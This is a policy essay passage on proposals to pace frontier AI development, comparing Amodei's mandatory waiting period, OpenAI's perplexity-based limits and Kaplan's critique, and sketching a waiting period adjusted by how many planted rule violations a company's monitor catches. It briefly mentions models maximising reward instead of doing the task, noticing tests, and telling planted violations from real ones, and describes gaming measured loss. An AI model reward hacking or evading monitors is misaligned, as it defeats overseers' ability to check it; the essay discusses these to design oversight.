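Amodei's November essay proposes legislation for frontier companies only. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed firms would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Every frontier company would also have to accept embedded evaluators, in a system modelled on bank supervision.

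One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. The aim is to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can check the results. A qualified agency could extend the period. According to Diario TI's summary, the plan has no provision for shortening it.

The other principle is to block the training or use of models that pass certain levels of ability without equivalent improvements in safety. An agency would set those levels, and the essay gives no figures. This is an if-then commitment in which the government controls both the condition and the response.

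Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it over time, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems while delaying the training of its next model. The blog Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the delay. It also points out that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from the wait. If the wait became law, someone other than the company would need to decide which work is exempt.

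The wait may also delay AI progress less than its length suggests. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the wait in a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 14-day wait postponed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Each day of waiting therefore added about 2.6 days of delay in the shorter case and 2.1 in the longer one. If this ratio keeps falling, a 90-day wait would delay superintelligence by at most about six months, whereas Amodei had hoped that pacing could gain a year or two. These figures come from a single forecasting model, but the reason behind them is sound, and it means that a regulator should not judge a waiting period by its nominal length.

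Lengthening the wait would somewhat reduce American companies' lead over Chinese ones, but it would also give Chinese companies fewer new models to imitate. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. It concludes that the lead would probably survive a slowdown. If so, the United States could require a wait of a few months without an agreement with China, though the lead is small enough that regulators should still take it into account.

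Some critics think no waiting period is strict enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Banning such systems instead of searching for the right level of strictness makes sense only to people who think the systems would almost certainly do more harm than good.

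### Limits on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, proposed a series of limits on the models themselves. Developers would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The measure for these limits comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues for testing how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it for particular tasks.

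To measure perplexity, the developer runs the model on text that was not in its training data and records the probability *p* that it gave to each next token, a word or part of a word. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A loss of 0.99, the level of GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's main test, gives a perplexity of about 2.7, so the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2.

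OpenAI found that new abilities appeared as the loss fell. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, GPT-4 (with a loss of about 0.91) could reason usefully step by step, and models with a loss below 0.8 made advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects more surprises at losses between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He suggests that companies agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it, such as a replacement for today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

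These limits change only when the evidence justifies it. A year without incidents would not be enough on its own, but progress in monitoring would, so companies that want to continue have a reason to invest in safety research.

Pachocki himself listed the measure's weaknesses, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Developers use different test data, the number does not correspond to any task that people care about, and it does not reflect improvements made after this first stage of training. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and near it a small improvement may bring a large jump in ability. Lowering the limit in equal steps, such as from 0.75 to 0.70 to 0.65, could therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

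In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but he doubted that loss could serve as the main limit. His central objection is that reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, can make a model much more capable while the loss barely changes. The table gives some figures that IT之家 reports from his comparison, which uses a capability index where a higher score means a more capable model.

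| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had much the same loss, although they came out almost three years apart. A company that promised in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's loss could have made most of the progress since then without breaking its promise.

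Kaplan also fears that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task. In Anthropic's own tests, models with more of the first kind of training misbehaved somewhat less, with the score for misaligned behaviour falling from 3.19 for its smallest recent model to 2.67 for one of its largest. Kaplan warns that larger models may be better at noticing a test, so this comparison is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, the limit would slow the safer kind of progress.

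Finally, companies could manipulate the measured loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives any word with a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. An inspector would notice that, but might miss a subtler version. Suppose a model gives one token in every hundred a probability of 1 in 22,000 when it could have given it 1 in 2.7. Its loss rises by 0.09, which is enough to make a model with a loss of 0.82 look like GPT-4.

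Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies will keep inventing better training methods that they cannot use while they wait. The unused progress would build up, and a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. They still support the proposal, since the delay is real and an agreed standard can improve later, but only if an outside body judges compliance. Kaplan would combine several measures: tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, evidence of how much AI is speeding up research, evaluators inside the companies and a waiting period. A mixture is harder to manipulate than one number, but it is also harder to turn into a rule because the regulator has to decide what to do when the measures disagree.

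### A waiting period that can move both ways

Of these proposals, the waiting period is the easiest to write into law, because a regulator can measure time more easily than intelligence. As proposed, it can only get longer. The following design adds a maximum length, conditions for lengthening or shortening it, and an expiry date. The numbers are illustrative.

A company that finishes a much more capable model must wait 60 days before using it to develop the next one. During the wait, outside evaluators secretly plant 200 rule violations, such as attempts to copy files out of a secure area, in the work of the company's AI agents. To pass, the company's monitoring system must catch at least 190 of them.

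- If the company fails, the current wait grows by 15 days, and its next model starts from the longer period.
- After two passes in a row, the wait for the next model falls by 15 days, and the count starts again.
- The wait can never exceed 90 days without a new law, or fall below 15.
- The requirement expires after two years unless Congress renews it.

| Model | Violations caught (of 200) | Wait at the start (days) | Final wait (days) |
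|---|---|---|---|
| First | 196 | 60 | 60 |
| Second | 194 | 60 | 60 |
| Third | 181 | 45 | 60 |
| Fourth | 195 | 60 | 60 |
| Fifth | 197 | 60 | 60 |
| Sixth | – | 45 | – |

The lengthening trigger guards against a company's monitoring falling behind its models. With 200 tests, a monitor that really catches 97 percent of violations would pass about 96 percent of the time, and one that catches 90 percent would pass less than 1 percent of the time. With only 20 tests and a pass mark of 19, the weaker monitor would pass 39 percent of the time. The trigger will fail if companies train their monitors to recognise the evaluators' usual tricks, so the evaluators must keep changing them. Capable models may also learn to tell planted violations from real ones.

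If a company reports a serious incident, it should face a new round of tests but not a longer wait, so that companies have no reason to hide incidents. If evaluators discover an incident that the company failed to report, the wait should increase by 15 days.

Without the shortening trigger, one bad year could leave a long wait in place permanently, and companies would gain nothing from better monitoring. The two triggers also have to balance. If the pass mark were 194 instead of 190, a monitor that caught 97 percent would fail about four tests in ten and earn a reduction on fewer than one model in four. The wait would gradually rise to 90 days even though the monitoring had not worsened. The opposite danger is that a company passes because the evaluators have grown friendly with its staff. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, and the government could pay them.

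The ceiling tells companies from the start how strict the rule can become, which is the kind of disclosure Levmore wanted from advocates of small steps. It fails if 90 days proves too short, because a company with a dangerous model and a poor monitor could wait until day 91 and carry on. The law therefore needs a separate power to block a particular model, with a published reason and a right of appeal. Raising the ceiling would require a new vote, which a future Congress may be slow to hold.

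The expiry date keeps the rule from outliving the technology it was written for. But it also lets opponents end the rule just by preventing a vote, and Congress often fails to act. Companies might also postpone experiments until the rule lapses. Both problems are smaller if the rule falls back to a 15-day wait instead of disappearing, and if the duty to admit evaluators has no expiry date. Congress would then have two years of test results when it decided, and results would keep accumulating if it didn't act.

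The definition of "much more capable" needs as much care as the triggers. If the law covered only models that score at least eight points higher on a capability index than the one before, a company could avoid the waiting period forever by improving its models a little at a time. On the index that Kaplan used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, 3.6 scored 133 and 3.7 scored 140. Neither step reaches eight points, although the total gain is ten. The law should instead compare each new model with the last one that went through a waiting period. By that test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have had to wait.
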